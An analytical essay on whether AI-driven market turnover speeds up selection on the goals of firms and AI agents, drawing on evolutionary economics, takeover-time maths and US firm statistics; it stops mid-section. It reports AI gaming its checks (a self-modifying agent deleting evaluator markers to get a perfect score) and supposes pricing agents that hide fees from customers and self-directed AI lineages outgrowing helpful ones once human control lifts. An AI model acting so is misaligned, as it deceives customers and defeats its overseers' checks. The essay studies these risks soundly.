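# Does AI-driven economic turnover speed up selection on the goals of firms and AI agents?

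## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that AI makes selection in markets faster or stronger. Firms close and others open, trading desks drop strategies that lost money, and companies replace their software. This turnover involves selection when the survivors and newcomers differ in a lasting way from those that left because certain inherited traits helped their carriers survive, grow or get copied. The term comes from biology, and some economists have adopted it. AI agents are programs that observe, decide and act with little supervision. Because they work quickly and cost little to replace, markets full of them might sort firms and agents more quickly by the goals they pursue, including goals that nobody would have approved.

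An imaginary seller of phone cases runs ten pricing agents on an online marketplace. Each agent is a language model with its own page of instructions and a tenth of the stock to manage. Every Sunday the seller checks which agent earned the most that week, deletes the other nine and replaces them with copies of the winner, rewording each copy's instructions a little in case the change helps. Nobody reads the instructions closely. One week, an agent whose instructions happen to stress a low headline price starts showing delivery fees only at checkout. It earns the most, and by Monday nearly all the agents do the same.

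The seller has set up selection without meaning to. Selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation, a list that goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin in 1970. There is variation because the ten agents have different instructions. There is heredity because a copy resembles its original, so copies of an agent that hides fees will hide them too. There is differential propagation because the seller copies agents according to their earnings, which hidden fees raise, so the trait affects which agents get copied. If the ten agents were identical, the seller would have nothing to choose between. If it wrote every replacement from scratch, the replacements would not inherit the traits of last week's winner.

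Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built something close to this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Their market held twenty language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with instructions that a language model had rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which two random agents left each round and random parents supplied the copies. This kept variation and heredity but removed differential propagation. The control is useful because a trait can spread without selection. Chance removals can change a small population, which biologists call drift, and the rewriting step may itself be biased, for instance toward more elaborate instructions.

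### How economists came to see markets this way

The idea that markets select without anyone intending it is much older than AI. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) points out that under uncertainty, every action open to a firm has a range of possible outcomes, so advising the firm to maximise profit doesn't tell it which action to take. Alchian argued that economists could still predict a good deal by looking at which firms survive. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the traffic would end up there instead, even if every driver chose the same road as before.

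The same reasoning applies when wages rise. Even if no employer changes its workforce, the average firm will end up with less labour for each unit of capital, because firms that already used less labour have lower costs and survive more often.

Alchian argued that to survive, a firm needs only positive profits, which means doing better than its actual rivals, even if by luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So we can infer little about the strategy of a firm that has lasted a hundred years unless we know how many firms started out.

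Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953, that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. He argued that whatever moves managers, even habit or guesswork, firms that happen to act as a profit-maximiser would will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, call this the market selection hypothesis and split it into two claims: that markets drive out firms that don't maximise profit, and that the textbook equilibrium describes the eventual result. In their model, markets do drive out such firms, under reasonable conditions, when firms can grow only from retained earnings. But prices may then cycle without ever settling into the equilibrium, and once firms can draw on outside investors, those with mistaken beliefs can keep inefficient firms in business. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the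 Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that in the models in his 1964 dissertation, too, Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both admire Alchian's paper. Both can admire it because "good enough to survive" is easy to confuse with "as good as possible". Firms and AI agents can have many different goals in a market that removes only loss-makers, but hardly any in one that removes everything short of maximum profit.

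For Alchian, imitation plays the part of genes. Firms copy the visible practices of successful firms, such as markups and accounting ratios, and sometimes a bad copy turns out to be an improvement. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter were more definite in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which likened firms' routines to genes because firms pass on these settled ways of doing things. Hodgson and Knudsen's *The Firm as an Interactor* (2004) refines this by treating the firm as the carrier of routines. The routines are copied, and how well the firm does in the market determines which of them last.

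Routines can also change without any firm dying. Nelson and Winter (2002), in *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, describe them as shaped by both learning and selection. If the phone-case seller edits a running agent's instructions because sales were poor, that is learning, whereas the Sunday replacement is selection. The two can look identical from outside because both move the average price on the site, but only selection depends on turnover, the rate at which members of a population leave and others replace them.

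### Three clocks

People who say that AI speeds up economic evolution tend to have one clock in mind. There are at least three.

The decision cycle is the time a firm or agent takes to observe, decide and act once. If each pricing agent updates its prices every minute, it completes 10,080 cycles a week. The generation time is the average time before a firm, strategy or agent is replaced or copied, which is one week in this example. The oversight lag is the time from a strategy's first harmful use to an effective response, including detection, decision and enforcement. If a consumer agency needs ten weeks to notice the hidden fees, ten to decide that they break a rule and twenty to make the seller stop, the lag is forty weeks.

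Now give the seller a model that updates prices every second. Decisions per week rise sixtyfold, to about 600,000. The generation time is still a week, because Sunday comes no sooner, and selection runs on the weekly clock. Faster decisions might matter by another route, though. A week's earnings now rest on more trials, so the ranking may reflect luck a little less and the instructions a little more. That would make selection stronger in each generation while leaving the generations as long as before. (It wouldn't help with luck that lasts all week, such as one agent having charge of the cases for a phone that suddenly sells well.)

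Dividing the oversight lag by the generation time gives the number of rounds of copying a strategy can go through before anyone stops it. A lag of forty weeks allows forty rounds with weekly replacement and 280 with daily replacement. The number of rounds the strategy needs to spread depends on its advantage over the alternatives. That advantage and the generation time together determine its takeover time, which is the time it needs to grow from a given small share of the population to a given large one. Inside the invented company, one Sunday was enough because the winner filled every slot. Spreading to other sellers would take longer, since they would first have to notice the strategy and copy it, or lose business to those who had. Agents inside a firm and firms inside a market are separate populations, and their generation times may differ by a factor of hundreds.

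### Goals, behaviour and two senses of misalignment

The claim is about the goals of firms and agents, but markets reward what firms and agents do, so they can select on goals only indirectly. Alchian wrote that the reasoning or motivation behind a success "does not matter". For example, two pricing agents might both charge £9.99, one because it was instructed to maximise the seller's margin and the other because it was instructed to match the largest rival. While the rival charges £9.99, no ranking of their results can distinguish the two agents. If the rival leaves the market, they will set different prices, and only then can selection act on the difference between their goals.

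A goal here is a disposition that guides behaviour across many situations, including ones that have not come up yet. Hodgson and Knudsen likewise distinguish human habits from behaviour, since a habit can go unused for years until something triggers it. They add that people pick up habits by copying what others visibly do, so the copied behaviour may rest on quite different inner workings. A rival seller that sees the hidden fees and imitates them may have copied only that practice. The phone-case seller copies the whole page of instructions, including whatever else it would make an agent do in situations that have not arisen.

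Selection can also shift behaviour when no agent has a goal concerning the market. Pilgrim and colleagues gave their agents no memory, no feedback and no information about how the market paid, yet the population still moved toward whatever the payment rule rewarded. Evidence that behaviour has changed under competition is therefore not enough to support the claim, which needs evidence that goals have changed.

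"Misaligned" also covers two separate failings. A misaligned strategy succeeds in competition while working against its owner's aims or against the public interest. An agent that hides delivery fees benefits the seller but cheats customers. An agent that offers excessively generous return terms does customers little harm but loses the seller money. It still wins this week because its sales count now and the refunds arrive next month.

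The Fresh Economic Thinking blog post *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* gives a worked example of how competition inside a firm can hurt the firm. In a company with fifteen cooperative employees and five who gain at their colleagues' expense, each of the five earns 12.5 and each of the others earns 7.5. The company makes 175 in total, compared with 200 if all twenty cooperated. A boss who promoted the top earners would be selecting for employees who lower the company's total, and would eventually suffer for it if there were enough competition between companies.

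The two failings also differ in who has a reason to step in. The seller wants to catch the refund trick and can do so as soon as it checks its accounts properly. It has no such reason to stop the hidden fees, because they make it money. Customers, the marketplace or a public authority have to stop those, and they all have less information than the seller. The same agent can therefore face a short oversight lag for harm to its owner and a long one for harm to everyone else.

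### The argument in six premises

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into six premises:

1. AI shortens decision cycles.
2. Shorter decision cycles raise turnover.
3. Turnover removes firms and agents by their traits and not at random.
4. Replacements inherit the goals of what they replace or copy.
5. Competition favours misaligned strategies.
6. Oversight reacts more slowly than those strategies spread.

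Premises 1 to 4 support the fairly mild conclusion that AI speeds up selection on goals in whatever direction the market pushes. This becomes a warning only if premises 5 and 6 also hold. Most of the six premises can be partly true, and the less true they are, the weaker the conclusion.

If premise 1 fails, the argument can't use quicker decisions to explain why turnover would rise. Turnover might still rise for another reason, most obviously that copying an agent costs almost nothing. The argument could then still hold, but it would need a new first step.

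If premise 2 fails, the same agents and firms stay in place and only act faster. A bad pricing agent then does more damage in a week than it used to, but the mix of strategies in the market does not change any faster than before.

Without premise 3, turnover produces drift, which is random change in how common each strategy is. Higher turnover speeds up this change. A misaligned strategy may disappear or become common by luck, and it becomes common more easily in a small population than a large one, but it has no steady tendency to spread. An observer who looked only at the survivors could easily mistake their luck for an advantage, as with Borel's coin-tossers.

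Premise 4 can fail in two ways. Replacements may inherit nothing relevant, in which case there is no selection, however fast the turnover. Or they may inherit behaviour without the goal behind it. Hidden fees would then still spread, but a rule against them would solve the problem, because the agents would have no goal that made them look for another trick.

Premise 5 specifies the direction of selection, and it draws on the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favours selfish AI systems. If the premise were false, and customers left sellers who hide fees while owners promptly dropped agents that lose them money, fast turnover would be welcome because it would remove misaligned strategies sooner.

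If only premise 6 fails, misaligned strategies still appear and spread, but authorities catch them before they dominate. Society still bears the expense of policing and the harm done in the meantime. The premise compares two speeds, so the length of the oversight lag alone can't show whether it holds. An authority that needs three years to act may be fast enough for firms that turn over in decades, but far too slow for software that its owner replaces every week.

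## How fast selection works

Whether an authority is too slow depends on how long a strategy takes to spread, which is called its takeover time. A model with only two types is enough to estimate takeover time.

Suppose that a share p of the pricing agents on a marketplace hide delivery fees and the rest show them. In each generation, survival and copying multiply the number of hiders by one factor, a, and the number of other agents by another, b. The odds p/(1 − p) are the number of hiders for every agent that shows its fees, so each generation multiplies the odds by a/b. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition: every generation adds the same amount, s = ln(a/b), to the log-odds. This s is the selection strength. After n generations:

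ln[pn / (1 − pn)] = ln[p0 / (1 − p0)] + s × n

Putting the target share p1 in place of pn, solving for n and multiplying by the generation time G gives the takeover time:

T = (G/s) × ln[p1(1 − p0) / (p0(1 − p1))]

At s = 0.05, the ratio of hiders to the rest of the population grows by about 5% per generation. The hiders need ln(99)/0.05, or about 92, generations to go from 1% of the population to 50%. That takes 92 years if a generation lasts a year, 92 days if it lasts a day, and under four days if it lasts an hour.

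Doubling s halves the time a strategy takes to reach half the population. A strategy whose starting share is 100 times smaller, one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, needs only twice as long. Early growth is easy to overlook, since after 46 generations, half the time to a majority, the hiders still make up only about 9% of the agents.

The formula needs a target below 100% because the share approaches 100% without reaching it. Real populations are finite, so one type can fill them completely. Researchers who study genetic algorithms, programs that search for solutions by copying and altering the better candidates, define takeover as filling the whole population. *From Cells to Islands* (2008), for example, defines takeover time as the number of generations the best candidate needs to do this when selection is the only process at work.

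s may not stay constant. Hiding fees may become less profitable once most sellers do it and customers learn to check. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, uses the same log-odds measure for microbes and shows that s can change as a population becomes crowded or as one type becomes common. An estimate of s from a strategy's early growth may therefore be a poor guide to its later growth.

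### Strength per generation and speed per year

Selection strength, s, is the gain in log-odds per generation. The speed of selection, s/G, is the gain per unit of time, where G is the generation time. Chevin separates them because an hourly rate for bacteria and a daily rate for worms can be compared only after multiplying each by the organism's generation time.

For regulators, the rate of selection per year matters more than the rate per generation. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* recommends yearly rates for the spread of drug resistance, partly because researchers disagree about how many generations malaria parasites go through in a year. One group assumed six and another assumed two, so from the same yearly spread they would calculate strengths of selection per generation that differ by a factor of three.

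Shortening the generation time, G, speeds up selection only if the advantage per generation, s, falls proportionally less than G does. The claim that AI speeds up selection usually assumes that s stays constant. Suppose sellers that hide fees reinvest their extra profit once a year, so that their odds grow by 5% a year. If they switch to reinvesting daily, and a generation is one round of reinvestment, there are 365 times as many generations, but each contributes only 1/365 of the yearly advantage. The hiders still need 92 years, or about 33,500 daily rounds, to go from 1% to 50%.

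Whether faster turnover speeds up selection depends on how success leads to growth or copying. When firms grow from retained earnings, as in Blume and Easley's model, half the time brings roughly half the earnings and half the growth. The phone-case seller instead copies the top earner, however small the lead, so one daily ranking could in principle have the same effect as one weekly ranking. In tournament selection, a common method in genetic algorithms, the program picks a few candidates at random and copies the best, again regardless of the size of the lead. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* calculates how the selection pressure rises with the number of competitors in each tournament. On this argument, an owner who ranks software agents can speed up selection among them much more easily than anyone can speed up selection among firms.

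Shorter rounds can also change which strategy wins. The agent with overly generous return terms wins a weekly ranking but would probably lose a yearly one, which would count the refunds. So s can be positive with one generation time and negative with another. Levinthal and Posen, in *Myopia of Selection*, found a related problem in simulations of firms that were still adapting. Selection made systematic errors and could remove firms that would have done well had they lasted longer. These errors varied markedly with how the firms searched for improvements.

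### Luck in the rankings

Luck affects a ranking by one day's sales more than a ranking by a year's sales. If luck is independent from day to day, the better agent's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of days, while the typical size of the luck grows only with the square root of that number. Relative to luck, the lead is therefore √365, or about 19, times smaller in a daily ranking than in a yearly one.

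When luck dominates the ranking, s shrinks by about the same factor. But there are 365 times as many rounds, so on balance selection runs about 19 times faster. This gives a middle case between the two extremes:

| What happens to a yearly advantage of 5% when rounds become daily | s per daily round | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every round has the full advantage | 0.05 | 92 days |
| Daily luck blurs the ranking | 0.0026 | 4.8 years |
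| The rounds divide the advantage among them | 0.00014 | 92 years |

*Efficiency Enhancement of Genetic Algorithms via Building-Block-Wise Fitness Estimation* gives a similar square-root rule for genetic algorithms. In its approximate formula, noise multiplies the time to convergence by √(1 + N/F), where N is the variance due to noise and F is the variance due to real differences between candidates. Convergence takes about 41% longer than it would without noise if N equals F, and about ten times as long if N is 99 times F.

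An owner can reduce the noise by testing each agent for longer, but this leaves time for fewer rounds. Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, proved that on their test problem the running time is exponential in the size of the problem when too few trials are averaged per candidate, polynomial with a moderate number, and exponential again with too many.

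Shorter decision cycles allow more trials per day, which could keep s up while G falls, but only if each decision brings new evidence. For example, a shop with forty customers a day can learn from only forty customers a day, no matter how often it changes its prices.

Persistent luck is a worse problem because more rounds of selection don't average it out. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated fifty firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Each period, they replaced the worst 10% with new firms, half of them highly skilled. In one version, each firm kept its initial luck for life, and that luck came from a distribution with frequent extreme values. The share of highly skilled firms rose at first, then fell back to about half, where it had started. A firm needed an extreme result to survive a hundred periods, and extreme results came mostly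 from luck. When firms instead drew new luck from the same distribution every period, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising.

In another version of the simulation, luck accumulated over a firm's life. When enough firms were removed per period, the share of skilled firms again eventually declined, so higher turnover made the outcome worse. At the phone-case seller, an agent has lasting luck if it is in charge of cases for a popular phone, and ranking agents hourly would only make the seller copy that agent more often.

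### Drift

A model that Patrick Moran published in 1958 has no ranking. Each step picks one member of the population at random to copy and one at random to remove. If one of twenty agents hides fees, the next step is as likely to add a hider as to remove one, so the expected share of hiders stays at 5%. The actual share varies randomly until hiders have either disappeared or filled the population, and their chance of filling it is one in twenty. Running the steps a thousand times faster brings the outcome a thousand times sooner but doesn't change that chance.

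This is why random turnover doesn't select for any trait, however fast it is. It can still look like selection, because one agent's descendants can replace all the others by chance. In Moran's model with twenty agents, it takes only about twenty generations on average until all of them descend from one original agent. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) propose a "noise takeover time" as one measure of this effect. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition in which agents were replaced at random, at least as fast as the average in their markets, and found no statistically significant change in the agents' traits.

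Chance also eliminates most new strategies that have an advantage. With s = 0.05, a single fee-hiding agent among twenty has a 7.7% chance of taking over in Moran's model, not much more than the 5% it would have with no advantage. Among a thousand agents, its chance is 4.9%, compared with 0.1% with no advantage. As a rough rule, selection outweighs drift when s is larger than one divided by the population size. The takeover-time formula describes only the strategies that succeed. Faster turnover doesn't improve a new strategy's chance of taking over, but it may produce more new strategies per year, so the first success could come sooner.

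### Separating selection from copying and learning

A population's average can also move because its members change, or because copies differ from their originals in a consistent way. The Price equation, named after the theorist George Price, separates these effects from selection:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors a member leaves relative to the average, and Δz is the change in the trait from a member to its successors. A member that stays in place counts as its own successor. The covariance is the part due to selection and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The remaining term is the average change from members to their successors, weighted by how many successors each member leaves.

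Suppose two of ten agents hide fees. The seller replaces all ten, making two copies of each hider and six copies from the other eight. The covariance is 0.2, so selection alone would raise the share of hiders from 20% to 40%. But one of the hiders' four copies stops hiding fees when it is rewritten, which contributes −0.1 and brings the share to 30%. If the seller instead keeps all ten agents and edits an honest one to hide fees, the share also rises to 30%, but the covariance is zero and the whole change is learning.

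The Price equation is an accounting identity and makes no predictions on its own. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses it to describe both natural selection and the algorithms that train neural networks. In markets, a trend can speed up with turnover without any selection. For example, if a language model makes instructions slightly more elaborate whenever it rewrites them, higher turnover means more rewriting, so the instructions grow elaborate faster even when the seller picks agents at random.

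The copying term matters even more when AI systems design their successors. If copies are exact and each type's fitness (its rate of reproduction) is fixed, average fitness can't fall, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that average fitness can fall when each system may design something quite unlike itself. In the simplest counterexample, every AI designs one successor less fit than itself, so there are no alternatives to select among and fitness can decline towards zero.

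Harris shows that fitness does converge on the highest level the systems can reach under two added conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. So fast replacement isn't enough here either, because some designs also have to reproduce faithfully for long enough that their success can accumulate.

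### AI generations and human generations

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply this kind of calculation to lineages of AI systems, such as a family of models that share a training recipe. The inherited trait is how often members of a lineage spend resources on helping humans instead of on making more of themselves. A lineage's growth depends on this trait and on how humans reward and penalise its members. One AI generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts three months to a year, so a human generation contains about 25 to 120 AI generations.

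Suppose the type with the highest long-run growth rate starts out at a fraction z0 of a rival's size. Lo and Zhao prove that the expected number of AI generations before it catches up is at least

ln(1/z0) / (difference in growth rates)

This is the takeover-time formula for a target of 50%, with the difference in growth rates as s. Dividing it by M converts the result into human generations. The formula gives a lower bound on the expected wait because shocks hit a whole lineage at once, so the balance moves in jumps and the type that is catching up usually overshoots 50%. If the difference in growth rates is 0.05 and the starting ratio is 1 to 99, the expected wait is at least 92 AI generations, or 1.8 human generations if M is 50.

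Unlike drift, these shared shocks don't necessarily weaken as a population grows, because a failure in a model's weights or infrastructure can affect every copy of it. Lo and Zhao show that over k generations the systematic part of the gap (in logarithms) grows in proportion to k and the random part in proportion to √k. So the favoured type eventually wins, though it may be behind for a long time.

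They also calculate how quickly helpful behaviour would erode if humans stopped controlling which systems get deployed and gave no special support to the helpful ones. If helping takes 5% of a lineage's resources per AI generation and shocks are rare, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed systems falls to 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077 times its initial value over 50 generations.

The figure is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that helpful systems nearly go extinct in one human generation. If they start with 99% of the population, they still have about 88% after one generation and about 37% after two. Someone who checked only after the first generation would see a large helpful majority and might conclude that little was happening.

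Their simulations settle much more slowly. They start with 101 types, ranging from never helpful to always helpful, and run for 40 AI generations under human control before lifting it. The average behaviour then took a median of between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, depending on the case, to come close to its long-run value, or 12 to 45 human generations with M at 50. One likely reason is that neighbouring types grow at almost the same rate near the optimum, so s shrinks as the population approaches it. A formula with constant s underestimates how long this last stage takes.

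Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The settling times also depend heavily on the assumed cycle length. If the same 600 to 2,200 generations lasted a week each, they would take about 12 to 42 years. This again assumes that the advantage per generation stays the same in weekly rounds, which is doubtful for a trait like helping humans, whose value is slow to appear.

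### When agents learn and search

So far, types have kept their behaviour and only their shares have changed. The companion paper, Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares this with two faster ways of adapting. In the model, one of two actions succeeds each generation, and a lineage grows fastest in the long run if it divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The environment then shifts, and an action that used to succeed 40% of the time now succeeds 60%. One member in 10,000 already has the right behaviour for the new conditions, and everyone else has the old behaviour.

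Under Darwinian adaptation, behaviours stay fixed and the rare well-adapted lineage has to outgrow the less-adapted one. Under Lamarckian adaptation, the less-adapted lineage also learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap in adaptation each generation and passing on what it has learned. Under agent-directed adaptation, the less-adapted lineage first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from there.

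Lo and Zhao measure how many generations a population takes to cut the growth it loses by behaving wrongly to 1% of the initial loss. Darwinian adaptation takes about 145 generations, Lamarckian adaptation takes 22, and agent-directed adaptation takes 6.2 with one variant per generation. Using ten variants per generation reduces the last figure only to 3.9.

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Its advantage is about 0.081 per generation, so by the takeover-time formula it needs 114 generations just to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Lo and Zhao call this delay the "seed penalty". If no member has the right behaviour at the start, selection alone can never produce it, whereas learning can.

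The full ranking depends on how effective learning is. Let λ be the fraction of the gap that learning closes per generation and Δ the growth advantage of the well-adapted lineage. For sufficiently demanding targets, Lamarckian adaptation reliably beats Darwinian if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example, the threshold is 7.8%, only slightly below the assumed λ of 10%. Below the threshold, learning can slow the final stage of adaptation because it makes the lagging lineage more like the well-adapted one. This weakens selection against the lagging lineage without closing the gap quickly enough to compensate.

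If this comparison carries over to markets, the behaviour of AI agents could change quickly with hardly any turnover. When a firm keeps the same agents but lets them test and adopt new instructions every night, most of the change happens within the agents, and counting firm closures or agent replacements would miss it. This testing still involves a kind of selection, since the evaluator discards most variants, but the evaluator's criterion may not match what succeeds in the market.

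Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants gets it there sooner. Its score keeps improving while its real performance settles below the optimum. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect made-up tool use.

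Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because the lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the misdirected one, but this can be very slow when the error is small. If the evaluator in the example aims at 55% instead of 60%, Lo and Zhao's formulas imply that the agent gets close to the wrong target in about six generations. The correct lineage has an advantage of only 0.005 per generation, so starting from one in 10,000 it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. The correction also requires that such a lineage exists and that real-world success rewards the behaviour people wanted. In a market where hiding fees is profitable, selection would favour hiding them.

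## Firm entry and exit, and what AI has changed

Statistical agencies count firms, but nobody keeps a register of pricing agents. The firm counts give a fair idea of how long a generation of firms lasts and whether AI has shortened it.

In the first quarter of 2026, US employers opened 323,000 new private establishments, or 3.4% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026). Permanent closures, or deaths, take longer to confirm, so the latest figures are for the second quarter of 2025, when 310,000 establishments, or 3.3%, closed. Over the latest four quarters available for each, births totaled 13.8% of establishments and deaths 12.9%. At that death rate, an establishment lasts a little under eight years on average.

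An establishment is usually a single workplace, so these figures include branches that open or close while the firm stays in business. Rates for whole firms are lower. Newman and Fikri, of the Economic Innovation Group, put the US startup rate at 8.9% in 2021, after five years of little change.

Jobs move between workplaces faster than workplaces open and close. In the first quarter of 2026, opening and expanding establishments added jobs equal to 5.5% of private employment, and closing and contracting ones cut jobs equal to the same share. Job reallocation, the sum of the two, was 11%, although total employment barely changed. About four-fifths of both the gains and the losses came from establishments that stayed open. If markets select among firms, they probably do so more through growth and shrinkage than through closure.

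Selection through closure affects small firms far more than the large firms that employ most people. Closing firms shed 966,000 jobs that quarter, 937,000 of them at firms with fewer than 50 employees. Firms with 250 or more employees have about 75 million workers, and closures eliminated about 18,000 of those jobs, or one in 4,000, over the year to March 2026.

Turnover used to be higher. The startup rate for US firms fell from about 13% around 1980 to about 8% in the 2010s. Poleg's dashboard of Census data shows that new establishments were still a smaller share of the total in 2023 than in the late 1970s. Over the same decades, computers and the internet let firms reprice, reorder and communicate much faster. These shorter decision cycles didn't prevent the decline in turnover, which is a reason to doubt that they raise turnover automatically (premise 2).

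### What counts as a death

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an establishment as dead when it has had no employees in the last month of four quarters in a row. If a shop owner lets the last employee go, hands the work to AI agents and keeps trading, the Bureau will still count the shop as dead. A business whose founder starts alone with AI agents and never hires anyone will not appear as a birth. According to the Census Bureau's *About this Program*, its annual Business Dynamics Statistics, which count whole firms, also leave out the self-employed. If AI mainly produces businesses without staff, both series will miss most of them.

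The Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ* defines a firm death as a firm and all its establishments ceasing operations, so a firm that disappears in a merger or acquisition does not count as an exit. For a study of selection, this is right when the buyer adopts the firm's routines throughout a much larger company, which is closer to reproduction than to death. But if the buyer acquires a rival to shut down its product, the definition misses a real exit, because the routines end even though the offices stay open.

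Many true closures aren't selection either. Owners retire, leases run out, and buildings burn down. In the spring of 2020 the quarterly death rate of US establishments rose from 2.9% to 4.0%, then fell to 2.8% the next quarter. Whether a business survived the first months of the pandemic depended heavily on its trade and location. A restaurant that overcharged its customers had to close its dining room on the same day as one that treated them well. The rise in the death rate quite possibly involved no selection at all on how restaurants treated customers.

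*Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) gives official US figures showing that 79.6% of new businesses survive their first year, 50.6% reach five years and 34.7% reach ten. If these figures described a single cohort, the risk of closing would be 20% in the first year, about 11% a year until the fifth and about 7% a year after that. This decline may be a sign that exit is selective, with weak firms closing early and strong ones surviving.

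But the risk of dropping out also falls over time for Borel's coin-tossers, even though none of them is better at tossing coins than the others. It falls because those still playing after a long time have usually built up a lead. The number of pairs still playing drops by about 29% whenever the elapsed time doubles, which is close to the 31% drop in surviving businesses between the fifth year and the tenth. The match is poor for younger businesses, since the game would remove 55% between the first year and the fifth and the real figure is 36%. I therefore wouldn't treat coin-tossing as a model of business.

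 Still, survival by age can't separate lasting differences between firms from accumulated luck.

### Whether exit is selective

A better test compares firms that close with similar firms that don't. Less productive firms are usually more likely to close, but most studies measure productivity by revenue because they have no data on quantities. By that measure, a bakery that charges double for the same loaf looks twice as productive.

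Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in their 2008 paper *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*. They used US manufacturing censuses from 1977 to 1997 to study eleven products that hardly differ from one plant to the next, such as white bread, block ice and ready-mixed concrete. Because they knew physical quantities, they could separate a plant's efficiency from demand for its output. Both reduced the risk of closing, but demand mattered much more. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand was roughly five percentage points less likely to close before the next census, five years later, compared with about one point for a plant equally far above average in physical efficiency.

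So whether a plant exited these industries depended on its profitability and only loosely on its efficiency. This matters for the wider claim because a firm can raise its profits without becoming more efficient. For example, hidden delivery fees would raise a firm's profits and also make it look more productive in any study that measures productivity by revenue.

Selection on productivity also seems to have weakened. In their 2020 paper *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda asked whether US job reallocation had declined because conditions had become calmer or because firms responded less to the same changes. Their data covered manufacturing plants from the early 1980s and firms across the private economy from the late 1990s, both up to 2013.

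The shocks to firms' productivity had become more widely dispersed, but a given productivity advantage led to less employment growth than before, counting a closure as the loss of all a firm's jobs. Selection on productivity had therefore weakened, even though there was more variation to select from.

*Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (Dosi, Moschella, Pugliese and Tamagni, 2015) splits the productivity growth of manufacturing industries in France, Germany, the UK and the US into two parts, one from firms improving and one from more productive firms gaining ground. Improvement within firms contributed most of the growth, so in the terms of the Price equation, learning outweighed selection. Productivity explained only about a fifth of the differences in how fast firms grew, and recent changes in productivity mattered more than its level. The analysis covers only firms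 that stayed in business, so it leaves out whatever entry and exit contribute.

All this evidence predates generative AI. It also concerns selection on productivity, which affects profit directly. Selection on a goal that affects profit only occasionally is likely to be even weaker.

### An example with two types of firm

Suppose 99% of the firms in an industry are of a common type, and 10% of these close each year. The other 1% are of a rival type, and 5% of these close each year. Whenever a firm closes, an entrepreneur replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

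After one year, 90% of the common type and 95% of the rivals are left. The replacements copy the survivors in proportion to their numbers, so they don't change the ratio of the two types. The selection strength is therefore s = ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054 per year. By the takeover-time formula, the rivals take ln(99)/0.054, or about 85 years, to grow from 1% to 50%, even with the large advantage of half the common type's risk of closing.

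Ten times the turnover could mean two quite different things:

| Case | Common type closing within a year | Rival type closing within a year | Time from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 10% | 5% | 85 years |
| Ten times the turnover, equally selective | 65% | 40% | 8.5 years |
| Ten times the turnover, extra closures random | 65% | 63% | 85 years |

In the second row, ten years of the original closures happen in one year. In the third, the extra closures hit both types equally, multiplying both survival rates by the same factor, so the ratio between them, and therefore s, does not change. An observer who knew only that 65% of firms closed each year could not tell whether one type would soon replace the other or take a lifetime to do so.

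The example also depends on founders copying the firms that survive. If founders ignored who had survived, and 1% of new firms were always of the rival type, that type's share of all firms would level off at about 2%, because rival firms last twice as long. Higher turnover would only make it reach that level sooner.

Real differences in survival may be much smaller than the one in the example. If a fifth of plants close between manufacturing censuses, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's five-point advantage from strong demand implies an s of about 0.06 per five years and a takeover time of about 380 years. The one-point advantage from physical efficiency implies about 1,850 years. These rough figures count only closures, and differences in growth would shorten the takeover times, perhaps by a lot.

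### Entry since ChatGPT

News reports of a startup boom usually rely on counts of business applications, which in the US are requests for a tax number. Few of these applications lead to a firm with employees. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) recorded 534,947 applications in September 2026 and projected that 29,022 of them, about 5%, would do so within a year.

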